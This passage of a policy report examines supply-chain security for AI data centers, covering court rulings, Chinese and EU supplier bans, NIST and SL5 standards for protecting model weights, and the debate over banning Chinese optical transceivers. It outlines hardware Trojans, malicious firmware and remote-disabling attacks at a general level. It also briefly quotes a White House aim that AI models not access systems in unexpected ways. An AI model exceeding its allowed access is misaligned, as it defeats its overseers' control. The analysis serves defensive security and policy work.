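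The wording of the two laws helps explain the difference. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while section 4713 refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one. Anthropic argued that section 4713 required bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority disagreed and gave "manipulate" and "deny" their ordinary meanings, which do not depend on motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant hidden and deliberately subversive acts.

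The Pentagon has good reason to want to know whether a supplier will restrict software that soldiers depend on. But an openly stated contract term is not tampering, and the buyer can negotiate or go elsewhere before relying on the product. If the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, agencies could treat ordinary license conditions as a security risk. CCIA, whose members sell to the government, warns that this uncertainty could discourage technology companies from defense work, which would leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers.

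### How China and Europe choose suppliers

China both approves and bans suppliers. In December 2023 a state testing center published a list of 18 processors it had approved as "safe and reliable" for government computers. The list included chips from Huawei and Phytium but none from Intel or AMD. Earlier that year China's internet regulator announced that the American memory maker Micron had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying its products. The regulator did not publish detailed evidence.

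China's Commerce Ministry also keeps an Unreliable Entity List, which it can use to bar foreign companies from trading with or investing in China. In April 2025 it added 11 American companies, including the drone maker Skydio. The ministry can remove companies that change the conduct it objected to, so it can use the list to bargain with them.

China's restrictions on AI chips go beyond individual companies. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told new data centers with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The guidance protects those data centers from American export controls and from any backdoor in an American chip. Like China's warnings about the H20, it also steers buyers toward Huawei, so security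 may not be the only motive.

The European Union has left most decisions to its member countries. In its 2020 "toolbox" for 5G mobile networks, it advised governments to assess each supplier, including its exposure to pressure from a foreign state, and to keep high-risk suppliers out of sensitive parts of the network. By mid-2023, only ten of the 27 countries had restricted or excluded high-risk suppliers. Germany later agreed with its phone companies to remove Huawei and ZTE parts from the core of its 5G networks by the end of 2026, with more time for other functions.

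In January 2026 the European Commission proposed binding rules that would let the EU identify high-risk suppliers across 18 critical sectors and force mobile operators to remove those suppliers' equipment. A common rule would prevent one country's weak controls from exposing its neighbors. Lithuania has a narrower rule for energy equipment. Since May 2025 it has barred companies from China and other countries it considers hostile from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery sites. Owners can keep Chinese inverters if a trusted system controls them, which costs less than replacing the hardware but protects less well against a hidden radio or malicious firmware.

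### Have the lists reduced risk?

The lists have kept some products off the market. In October 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, announced that online stores had removed several million listings for prohibited Chinese electronics. A year later he described the process as "working exceptionally well" (Neenan, *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*, 2026). But the number of removed listings doesn't measure how many devices people would have bought or how many attacks the bans prevented, and no public study appears to have done so.

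Older equipment is a large gap in these bans. Corrigan (2024) told a congressional commission that agencies had been slow to carry out procurement bans and that cost and bureaucracy could weaken the bans. A 2022 study he co-wrote found that at least 1,681 state and local bodies bought equipment from the five companies named in section 889 between 2015 and 2021. Congress ordered small phone companies to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, but for years provided less than half of the nearly $5 billion they needed. It authorized the rest in December 2024.

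The hacking campaigns that officials cite to support the router ban are weak evidence for it. In one of them, Volt Typhoon, Chinese state hackers hid their activity behind hijacked home and office routers. Most of those routers came from the American companies Cisco and Netgear and were too old to receive security updates. A ban on new foreign models would not have removed them, and it may encourage people to keep old routers longer if new ones cost more.

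Excluding a supplier removes its direct control over equipment the buyer would otherwise have installed. For example, a Chinese official cannot order Huawei to disable a machine that contains nothing from Huawei. American telecom companies must already report each year whether they have obtained equipment on the Covered List, so regulators could at least measure whether exposure to listed suppliers is shrinking.

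## What do security standards ask of AI data centers and their suppliers?

A buyer that keeps a supplier can still set conditions for it, and can take those conditions from security standards. In the United States, most of these standards are voluntary for private AI data centers, and the ones that cover AI hardware in detail are still drafts.

### NIST's general rules

NIST's main catalog of security measures, SP 800-53, contains more than 1,000 controls, which are short requirements such as inspecting equipment for tampering. A companion guide, SP 800-161, explains how to apply these controls to suppliers. The current version of the guide, issued in 2022 and updated in 2024, calls for organizations to keep an inventory of suppliers, assess each one, test for counterfeits and write security requirements into contracts.

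The inventory only has to cover tier 1 suppliers, so it can miss a single-source dependency further down the chain. Contracts are supposed to extend the requirements to lower tiers by making each supplier impose them on its own suppliers. But suppose an AI company rents machines from a cloud company, which buys them from a server maker, which buys accelerators from NVIDIA, which buys wafers from TSMC. The AI company's requirements reach TSMC only if all three companies in between pass them on.

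Many of the controls also contain blanks for the organization to fill in. The inspection control, for example, lets each organization choose which equipment to inspect and whether to inspect it at random, on a schedule or only when something looks wrong. An operator that looks at one server a year could say that it follows the control, just as one that X-rays a hundred a month could.

### Why existing rules fit AI clusters badly

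NIST's SP 800-234 (2026) is an overlay, a set of adjustments to an existing list of controls, for supercomputers, which resemble AI data centers. It builds on NIST's "moderate" baseline, which includes inspection and anti-counterfeiting measures but not the tamper-protection program included in the "high" baseline.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compared widely used standards, including SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of data centers that train leading AI models. It found that the standards work well in the settings they were written for, but several of their assumptions fail in an AI cluster.

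| Common assumption | Situation in an AI training cluster |
|---|---|
| The traffic to inspect enters or leaves the building | Most traffic flows between accelerators, where there is no natural inspection point |
| Security tools can monitor the machines | The data may move too fast to monitor, and stopping a run to investigate wastes costly computing time |
| A backup is mainly a way to recover | A checkpoint, saved so that a training run can restart, is also a portable copy of the model |
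| The buyer can bargain with vendors | Few companies make the key hardware |
| Only classified sites need strong protection against spies who pick up stray electronic signals | Hostile states may consider the model valuable enough to try |

FAI also warns that an intruder who controls the BMCs and other management systems could spread across a whole cluster. It recommends treating the management network as the most sensitive one and vetting firmware suppliers. It also recommends starting from NIST's high baseline and adding an overlay for AI, which seems the better choice for buyers worried about tampering. The analysis covers only training centers with a single owner and user, so rented data centers may have further gaps.

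NIST's own draft on AI data centers, SP 800-239, contains less about suppliers. Guo and Tomlinson describe threats to hardware, software, datasets and ready-made models, but they limit the draft to the computing environment and leave the supply chain, along with buildings, power, cooling and staff, to a "correlative initiative" for which they give no name or timetable. Public comments were due by September 25, 2026, according to the draft's publication page. NIST does not appear to have published any supply-chain measures from that initiative by early December.

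Some of the draft's general advice would still help against tampering. It recommends hardware roots of trust and "zero trust", in which every user, device and program must keep proving its identity. Guo and Tomlinson write that zero trust stops an attacker from stealing a model even if one component is compromised. That is too optimistic if the component is an accelerator, which needs access to the model to work. An accelerator with a hardware Trojan could have a genuine identity and pass every check.

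### What the Security Level 5 standard demands

The most detailed demands come from the Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025 and named after the top level in a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume the attacker is a state operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They want AI companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach this level of protection within six months of deciding to do so.

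The March 2026 draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The strictest apply inside "weight enclaves", isolated networks that hold the most capable models. Accelerators there must support attestation and have these features:

| Feature | What the accelerator must do |
|---|---|
| Identity | Use a key built into the hardware to identify itself to other accelerators before exchanging data |
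| Memory | Block the rest of the server from reading sensitive data, even if an intruder controls the server |
| Connections | Encrypt all data sent to other accelerators |
| Firmware | Reject any version that lacks the manufacturer's signature |
| Programs | Check the signature on every program before running it |
| Physical protection | Resist or detect tampering with its computing cores and memory, where data is not encrypted |

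Thiergart and colleagues find that current products fall short in two ways. In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and program checks depend on a protected area of the server's main processor, but the accelerator should control them itself. Makers of commercial chips also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. Both gaps matter because the TEE.fail attack used physical means to extract keys from protected areas of processors. The draft doesn't assess Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

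Current accelerators also can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to leak data. Firmware could prevent this by accepting operations only in an approved order, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. But that design is for Huawei's Ascend chips, which American AI companies are unlikely to use. Alternatively, operators could merge many small operations into a few large programs and verify that none of them leaks data. They could do this without the chipmaker's help, but it would make their software more complicated.

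Requiring accelerators to accept only the manufacturer's firmware makes them harder to tamper with, but it prevents owners from fixing flaws without the manufacturer. This makes buyers more vulnerable to a supply cut-off if the manufacturer also stops issuing updates.

For suppliers in general, the SL5 draft mostly follows SP 800-161 directly. It requires AI companies to assess all suppliers continuously, investigate several tiers down the supply chain and screen outside developers who work on critical parts. They must inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. They should also use several suppliers for critical parts "where feasible", but this often isn't feasible for leading accelerators.

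The draft requires buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. They check that the server can't read protected memory, that attestation reports are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests would expose a missing or broken security feature, but a chip with a dormant Trojan would probably pass them. The draft doesn't give a sample size, which largely determines the chance of catching tampering that affects only a few chips.

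To limit the damage from undetected tampering, the draft requires connections between sites to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a backdoor in one does not expose the data. It defines "different suppliers" as different manufacturers, so both devices could still contain the same chip or firmware from a shared tier 2 supplier, as happened with servers that ran AMI's software.

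The other measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. The time needed to steal a model is then at least:

Time = size of the weights ÷ outbound speed limit

If the weights take up 2 terabytes and outgoing data is limited to 100 kilobytes per second, copying them out takes at least 231 days. At 1 megabyte per second, it takes at least 23 days. The limit works even if an accelerator inside the enclave has a backdoor, provided nobody has tampered with the device that enforces it. It does not prevent sabotage, and a company that needs to send out a lot of data might find it impractical. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set specific limits.

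### Does anyone have to comply?

The U.S. Congress has taken the first step toward a legal requirement. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense act, orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires. The framework must address counterfeit parts, poisoned data and tampering by adversaries. Its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. The Pentagon must then change its contract rules to require companies to follow the framework.

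| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-161 | Final | Federal agencies, and companies whose contracts require it |
| NIST SP 800-234 | Published in 2026 | Voluntary for private operators |
| NIST SP 800-239 | Published as a draft in July | Nobody |
| Section 1513 | Law since December 2025, with no deadline for the framework | Some defense contractors, once the Pentagon changes its contract rules |
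| SL5 standard | Preliminary draft | Nobody |

Section 1513 applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the Pentagon. It doesn't directly cover a chipmaker that only sells accelerators to one of those companies. The law's examples of covered technology are source code, model weights, methods, data and testing software, not chips or servers. But the definition includes "all associated components" and the law mentions counterfeit parts, which suggests that Congress had hardware in mind too. The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development, which gives contractors an argument against expensive hardware checks.

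The law required a progress report to Congress by June 16, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law-firm alert, points out that the law sets no deadline for implementing the framework. A related review of how the Pentagon secures its AI systems was due by August 31, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

The Pentagon has meanwhile weakened the program that Congress told it to build on. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether contractors protect sensitive information. Its second phase would have required many more of them to pass an outside assessment, but the Pentagon paused that phase in about mid-July, judging by the dates in Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026). Officials said the cost and bureaucracy were deterring small and new companies, Defense Daily reports. Contractors must still assess themselves, but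 self-assessment is especially weak for supply chains because even an honest contractor may not know who its tier 3 suppliers are.

Six companies, including NVIDIA, signed the White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, but it does not fill the gap. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027.

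Those standards concern how AI models behave. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the other commitments, which are to form a safety team, hire an auditor, publish a plan for the controls and aim to hold a board review. None of them mentions suppliers or hardware. The signatories could add both, and NVIDIA's participation would make the accord a convenient place to agree on security features for accelerators.

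### Can buyers impose demands on a dominant chip supplier?

Buyers would find it hard to enforce the SL5 demands on NVIDIA, which has more customers than it can supply. A buyer can write the demands into its contract and refuse accelerators that don't meet them, but another buyer would take the chips and the company that refused them would fall behind its competitors. FAI likewise expects the small number of hardware vendors to reduce buyers' leverage.

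Chipmakers have to include most of these features before they send a design to the foundry, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that developing them takes years. A buyer that waits until a chip is on sale can only accept or reject it, so AI companies would need to agree on requirements with chipmakers very soon to have suitable accelerators by 2028 or 2029. The draft lists the availability of such accelerators as an open question.

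The largest buyers, however, have some power. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, two direct customers accounted for 39 percent of NVIDIA's revenue, though direct customers can be server makers rather than data center operators. Some buyers also have alternatives to NVIDIA's chips. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, and Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to one million of Google's. NVIDIA has also cooperated on security before, developing the Caliptra root of trust with AMD, Google and Microsoft.

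Chipmakers are most likely to agree to features that many customers want. Encrypted connections and stronger memory isolation would appeal to any company that processes private data on rented machines. Chipmakers are less likely to agree to physical tamper protection for the computing cores, because only a few AI companies would need it and it could raise the cost of every chip. Those companies might have to pay for a special version. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists chip providers among the project's participants, but the draft's provisional list of contributors includes nobody from NVIDIA or AMD.

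TSMC makes chips for NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, so a buyer that switches to another designer's accelerators usually still depends on the same foundry. Switching therefore gives the buyer less leverage over the foundry than over the designer. The SL5 draft calls for anti-tampering measures during manufacturing, since a backdoor added at that stage could bypass every other protection. An AI company with no TSMC contract has little chance of enforcing these measures itself and must rely on the chip's designer to do so.

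The US government could add to the pressure on suppliers. Nevo proposes a national program to reach SL5 that would include work on hardware security, and public money could pay for features that too few private buyers want. Section 1513 is a weaker tool because the Pentagon buys a small share of the world's AI hardware, so a chipmaker might give up some defense sales rather than redesign its main product.

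Several companies can provide cables, power supplies and assembled servers, so buyers have much more leverage over these suppliers than over accelerator makers. They can insist on signed parts lists and the right to audit factories, and switch vendors if one refuses. For accelerators, buyers will probably have to rely on their own precautions for several years, such as sample tests, isolated networks and limits on outgoing data.

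## Should Chinese parts be removed from AI data centers, and at what cost?

A buyer can stop buying from a supplier that won't accept its conditions. Optical transceivers are the hardest case. Chinese companies make about two-thirds of the world's modules, and each module runs its own firmware. US officials spent much of 2026 considering an import ban. Whether a ban makes sense depends on what a malicious module could do and how quickly factories outside China could replace the Chinese supply.

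### What could a malicious transceiver do?

A fast transceiver contains lasers, light detectors, a signal processor and a small controller. All the data on the link passes through the signal processor, which cleans up the signal. The controller adjusts the lasers and reports readings such as temperature to the switch or server that holds the transceiver. These reports travel over a slow management connection, separate from the data, and operators can load new transceiver firmware over the same connection.

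Cignal AI (2026), a research firm that covers the optical market, sees "no bona fide security risk" in this design. It argues that a module, unlike Huawei's telecom equipment, has no outside management connection and cannot store or analyze data that moves so fast. The equipment that manages the module is not Chinese, and many large cloud companies encrypt the link anyway.

Cignal AI offers no test results and overstates its point about analysis. In the early 2010s, the test-equipment company JDSU sold the SFProbe, a module that looked like an ordinary transceiver but copied selected traffic and sent it over the network to an analyst. This shows that a module can be used to spy. But the SFProbe handled only 1 gigabit per second, and common AI modules now handle 800, so it doesn't prove that a spying circuit would fit unnoticed inside a much faster module.

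A spy would also have to get the stolen data out. The module could hide the data in the traffic it carries, but switches would then have to forward it out of the building. An AI cluster's internal network may have no direct route to the internet. The signal processors in Chinese modules are mostly American, so the module maker would have to tamper with one of those chips or add one of its own.

Encryption makes spying harder still. With MACsec, a standard method of encrypting network links, the switch or network adapter at one end encrypts the data before it reaches the module, and the device at the other end decrypts it. The module can read only some addresses and measure the timing and volume of traffic. The receiving device also rejects altered data. This protection fails if the module holds the keys. Cignal AI does not estimate how many links inside AI clusters use MACsec.

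To install malware on a switch, a module would need to exploit a flaw in the switch's software, which it could do by sending a malformed reply over the management connection. Encrypting the data link would not stop this, but the switch maker could patch the flaw once somebody found it.

Disabling the link is the easiest attack, because the controller only has to turn off a laser. Doing it at a useful moment is harder. A timer would need no outside signal, but modules installed on different days would fail on different days. A hidden signal in the traffic would be more precise, but the attacker would have to get it to every module. A malicious firmware update could reach many modules at once, but only if the operator installed it.

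| Attack | What the attacker needs | Does link encryption help? | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | A way to select data and a route out of the building | Yes, greatly | Low on encrypted links, higher on others |
| Malware | A flaw in the switch's or server's software | No | Possible, but dependent on another company's mistake |
| Remote disabling | Altered firmware and a trigger | Only against some triggers | Highest of the three |

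US regulators take a broader view of the danger. In its July 2026 order on components, the FCC argues that a part with digital logic can accept new firmware, respond to remote signals and activate dormant code years later. David Feith and Michael Sobolik, scholars at the Hudson Institute, had told the agency that attackers could exploit transceivers and other parts, and that the risks were especially great in data centers. The order supports its general argument with research on altered chips, phone modems and start-up firmware, but none of those studies examined a transceiver.

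The damage from a disabling attack would depend on the supply of spares. If each module took five minutes to replace, 50 technicians could replace the nearly 18,500 modules in an NVIDIA GB200 cluster in about 31 hours of work. Without clean spares, the cluster could stay offline for months while its owner competed for scarce modules. Dependence on Chinese factories would make sabotage much more harmful.

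### What the US government has done so far

The Commerce Department had prepared restrictions on Chinese data center equipment but shelved them after the United States and China agreed on a trade truce in October 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by Cignal AI. Cignal AI adds that the administration had also exempted transceivers from that year's tariffs, and it sees both decisions as reasons to doubt that a ban will happen.

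In the same month as the truce, however, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg recommended adding Innolight, Eoptolink and six other companies to the 1260H list of Chinese military companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The Pentagon added Innolight in June 2026, though private data centers can still buy from it.

On August 4, 2026, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models and that officials hoped to publish the ban before the end of the year. According to TechNode, Innolight replied that the FCC had issued no such document, and Eoptolink could not verify the report.

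In mid-September, news outlets reported that new FCC equipment rules did not cover Chinese transceivers, and iNews24 described the industry as relieved. Lee and Cheng (2026), in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*, connect this with the rule on logic-bearing components that the FCC adopted in July. That rule covers only parts from companies already on the Covered List, and the September 9 version of the list (FCC, 2026) names neither Innolight nor Eoptolink. The FCC cannot add a company on its own initiative, so their absence from the list doesn't show that officials had examined their modules and found them safe.

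The component rule could still become important. It covers almost any part that uses digital logic and a timing signal faster than 9,000 cycles per second, which would include a transceiver's controller. If a security agency put Innolight's transceivers on the list, the rule could also block new switches that contain Innolight's optical parts. TrendForce warns, in an analysis carried by I-Connect007, that this could affect designs that build the optics into the switch instead of using a plug-in module.

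The lobbying became public in November. *EXCLUSIVE-Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech* (2026), a republished Reuters story, reports that Microsoft and a few other companies met White House technology and security officials weeks after the August report. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a lobbying group, had already written to the FCC on August 13 to oppose a ban. According to the story, officials were considering a ban limited to modules that carry 3.2 terabits per second, four times as much as an 800-gigabit module. The investment bank Morgan Stanley does not expect production of those modules to increase substantially until 2028, or widespread installation until 2029.

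Some lawmakers want to act sooner. In September, members of both parties introduced a bill to keep Chinese-made transceivers out of sensitive government systems. The House committee on China has publicly urged the FCC to go ahead with a wider ban. The FCC had not announced one by early December.

### The arguments for and against a ban

IAPS consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and recommended identifying the important parts that come from China, then moving their production to more trusted places. It also recommended that Western governments develop a security standard for AI data centers, fund research on neglected defenses, and arrange for AI companies and governments to share information about break-ins and near misses.

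IAPS suggests that the US Commerce Department work with the Defense and Homeland Security departments to map these parts. Commerce could then discourage Chinese sourcing through a technology import rule and its export licenses for AI chips. The licenses would extend the policy abroad, since foreign data centers might have to avoid certain Chinese parts to get American accelerators. Mapping the parts first is sensible because banning one company's modules achieves little if the replacement supplier buys the same Chinese controller.

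The Foundation for American Innovation sees transceivers mainly as a source of Chinese leverage. It counts eight Chinese firms among the world's ten largest suppliers and notes that energy companies and phone networks depend on them too. But according to the Reuters story, it accepts that Coherent and Lumentum are too small to replace the Chinese suppliers. It therefore disagrees with the industry more about how urgently to end the dependence than about how large it is.

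Companies warn that a ban would cause severe delays. An unnamed equipment vendor quoted in Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* said it would leave "virtually nothing" under construction in the United States. ITI's John Miller told Reuters that accelerators cloud companies had already bought could sit unused for lack of transceivers. Both have an interest in opposing a ban, but independent analysts also expect serious disruption. Jimmy Yu of the research firm Dell'Oro said in Fierce Network's *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be ‘terrible,’ analysts say* that supply was already tight and that any disruption would raise prices sharply.

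China's embassy told Reuters in August that Beijing would take "all necessary measures" if US action caused material harm to its interests. Cignal AI thinks China could restrict supplies of indium phosphide and optical isolators, which stop light from reflecting back into a laser. Non-Chinese module makers need both. A sudden ban could therefore provoke China into cutting off supplies, as the ban's supporters fear, before American buyers had an alternative.

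### How many modules would be missing?

Nobody has published the Chinese share of American module purchases, so any estimate has to start from world figures. TrendForce attributes 46 percent of this year's manufacturing capacity to the Chinese exporters that serve North America. Counterpoint Research attributes nearly two-thirds of the world's modules to Chinese companies. This suggests that a ban could affect 46 to 67 of every 100 modules that American buyers want.

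The calculation below assumes that the ban follows the company, so Innolight's factories in Thailand offer no escape. It also assumes that modules already installed can stay, that nobody has a stockpile and that demand does not change:

Shortfall = modules banned − extra modules from other suppliers

Counterpoint says that other suppliers could not absorb Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months, but it does not say how much they could add, so the last column uses an invented increase of 25 percent.

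| Type of ban | Shortfall per 100 modules if other suppliers add nothing | Shortfall if they sell US buyers 25% more |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ban on all models | 46 to 67 | 33 to 59 |
| New models only, when they make up 20% of purchases | 9 to 13 | 0 to 5 |
| New models only, when they make up 80% of purchases | 37 to 54 | 23 to 45 |
| Only 3.2-terabit modules, before they go on sale | 0 | 0 |

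An immediate ban would cause a large shortage under any of these assumptions. A ban on new models would have little effect at first, but the effect would become severe as older models went out of production, unless other suppliers had expanded by then. This could happen quickly if regulators counted every revision as a new model. Cignal AI expects many revisions to 1.6-terabit modules and another round of cheaper 800-gigabit designs.

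The table may underestimate demand, because worldwide shipments of high-speed modules more than doubled in the year to early 2026. If American demand and all permitted supply both grew by 25 percent, the shortages would return to the percentages in the middle column.

Trade could shrink the gap, because Chinese modules that Americans could not buy would go to other countries, where customers might give up some of their non-Chinese modules. If American buyers wanted 60 percent of the world's modules and secured all of the 44 percent of capacity that Chinese companies do not own, they would lack 16 of every 60 modules they wanted, or 27 percent. But buyers in other countries would keep some of their non-Chinese modules, and American companies would have to test and approve the substitutes.

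A ban based on where parts are made could be far worse. Arnold & Porter's *The FCC’s Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), a law-firm analysis, notes that a transceiver ban modeled on the FCC's recent category bans would also cover American designs assembled abroad. According to one of Fierce Network's vendors, nobody makes transceivers in volume in the United States, so nearly all supply would depend on special approvals.

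A ban limited to modules made in China would still let Chinese companies ship from Thailand or Indonesia, and Innolight already uses the brand TeraHop for business outside China. Rules based on ownership, covering subsidiaries and relabeled products, would address the security concern much better than rules based on where the factory is.

### Price and delay

Making transceivers in the United States would cost more, but the increase is probably manageable. One vendor cited by Fierce Network expects a premium of about 25 percent, while customers expect to pay only 5 to 7 percent more. Chinese companies earn roughly 60 percent of the world's $7.7 billion in quarterly revenue from data-communication optics. A 25 percent premium on that share would cost buyers worldwide about $1.2 billion a quarter, slightly more than 1 percent of NVIDIA's data center revenue. Prices could rise much further during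 a sudden shortage.

Delay is likely to cost large data centers more. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of accelerators that it expects to use for five years. Each quarter they sit idle wastes about $50 million of their value, before counting lost sales. Counterpoint thinks import limits could delay new clusters by several quarters. Smaller buyers, such as broadband companies, might not get modules at all if the largest cloud companies bought most of the remaining supply.

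A rushed American production line would take two to three years to set up, according to both vendors cited by Fierce Network. Moving the whole network of suppliers could take five to ten years. Manufacturers would need buildings, machines and trained workers, many of whom are now in Southeast Asia. Production in allied countries might start sooner. Contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet could expand, but Cignal AI thinks they would need years to replace the three largest Chinese suppliers. They would also need confidence that Washington wouldn't reverse the ban six months later.

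### Alternatives to an immediate ban

A phased ban would give factories time to expand, because the 3.2-terabit threshold fits the two to three years that vendors say they need. The ban would still affect Innolight, which Cignal AI expects to be a leading maker of those modules. However, data centers would keep installing Chinese modules until about 2029 and using them for years afterwards. A published date would give investors more certainty than repeated reports of a possible ban.

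Government support could speed up the move. The second vendor praised a $42.5 billion federal broadband program that required some American-made equipment. Officials first asked manufacturers what they could realistically make, and the program assured them that customers would pay the higher price. With a similar guarantee for transceivers, the government would share the risk that new factories would lose their customers if cheap Chinese modules returned.

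A large operator can qualify a second supplier without waiting for a law. It would then be protected if one company stopped deliveries, and a malicious update from one supplier would not disable every link. But the second supplier may need the same scarce lasers or Chinese materials, and when factories are full, one buyer gains security partly by leaving less supply for others.

Stockpiling enough modules to replace Chinese supply would be impractical for most buyers. If Chinese suppliers provide 46 percent of modules, covering a 12-month gap would take about five and a half months' worth of all purchases, rising to about 16 months' worth for a 24-month gap at a 67 percent share. Buying that many would worsen the present shortage, and a change to faster equipment could make the stock obsolete. A smaller reserve of tested spares from another supplier would still be valuable after a fault or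 sabotage.

Large buyers could also demand the module's firmware source code, compile it themselves and refuse all other versions. The switch should block unapproved updates. These steps would make a malicious update much harder, but they would not reveal a Trojan in the controller chip, and a small supplier's customers may lack the bargaining power to demand them.

| Measure | Spying | Remote disabling | Supply cut-off |
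|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ban | Removes the Chinese module maker's access to new links | Removes its control over new links | Causes a shortage now |
| Phased ban | Reduces the risk slowly | Reduces the risk slowly | Allows time to build other factories |
| Second supplier | Limits how many links one company can reach | Limits how many links fail together | Helps if the suppliers do not share scarce parts |
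| Spare modules | No help | Speeds recovery | Covers a short interruption |
| Firmware inspection | Helps against altered code | Helps against altered code | No help |
| Link encryption | Strong protection for the content | Little help | No help |
| Ban at sensitive sites only | Protects those sites | Protects those sites | Causes little shortage |

A ban limited to the most sensitive sites would bring the most benefit for its cost. If those sites account for 2 percent of American demand for modules, replacing all their Chinese modules would take replacements equal to only about 1 percent of that demand. The September bill takes this approach for government systems. Officials could extend the ban to the few private data centers that hold the most capable models or run military work.

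For other data centers, encryption and control of firmware updates should come first, because operators can begin both without new factories. The government could then announce a firm date after which companies under Chinese control could no longer sell new models in the country. An immediate general ban would almost certainly cause a shortage, and the FCC has published no specific evidence of the attacks it would protect against. Evidence of a hidden disabling function in a widely used module would justify moving faster, even at a high cost.

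### Which other Chinese parts should go first?

The FCC's component order usefully distinguishes parts that process data from parts that don't. It treats a plain battery cell as a part without logic, but says that a battery management system probably contains logic. Both can fail or run short, but the management system can also carry out a hidden command. Officials can therefore replace a battery's controller without waiting for a new source of cells.

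| Part | Risk of hidden commands | Difficulty of replacement | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transceivers | Moderate | One to three years for large volumes | Encrypt links, control firmware, set a date for a phased ban |
| Inverters and battery controllers | High if they accept remote commands | Varies by product; no reliable general figure | Disconnect remote access, then replace the controllers |
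| Battery cells | Very low | Hard, since China makes nearly all LFP cells | Keep buying while other factories expand |
| Large transformers | Low, apart from attached electronics | Waits of up to four years | Keep buying and inspect the electronics |
| Circuit boards | Low unless someone adds a component | Months of tests for each design | Qualify a second supplier and inspect samples |
| Refined metals | None | About eight years for a new rare earth mine | Build reserves and guarantee prices for new producers |

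Connected inverters and battery controllers deserve attention before transceivers, because many accept commands from outside the building and a failure could cut power to thousands of machines. The FCC's July listing blocks new foreign-made models of some inverters but leaves existing ones in place. Owners can disconnect those from the maker's remote service while they look for replacements, provided someone else can monitor the equipment and install security fixes.

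Removing Chinese metals or battery cells would do little to prevent tampering and could stop construction. Buyers should worry about losing access to these supplies, so new mines and factories are needed long before any ban. Transformers need a similar approach, because rejecting a working Chinese unit could leave a data center without power for years.
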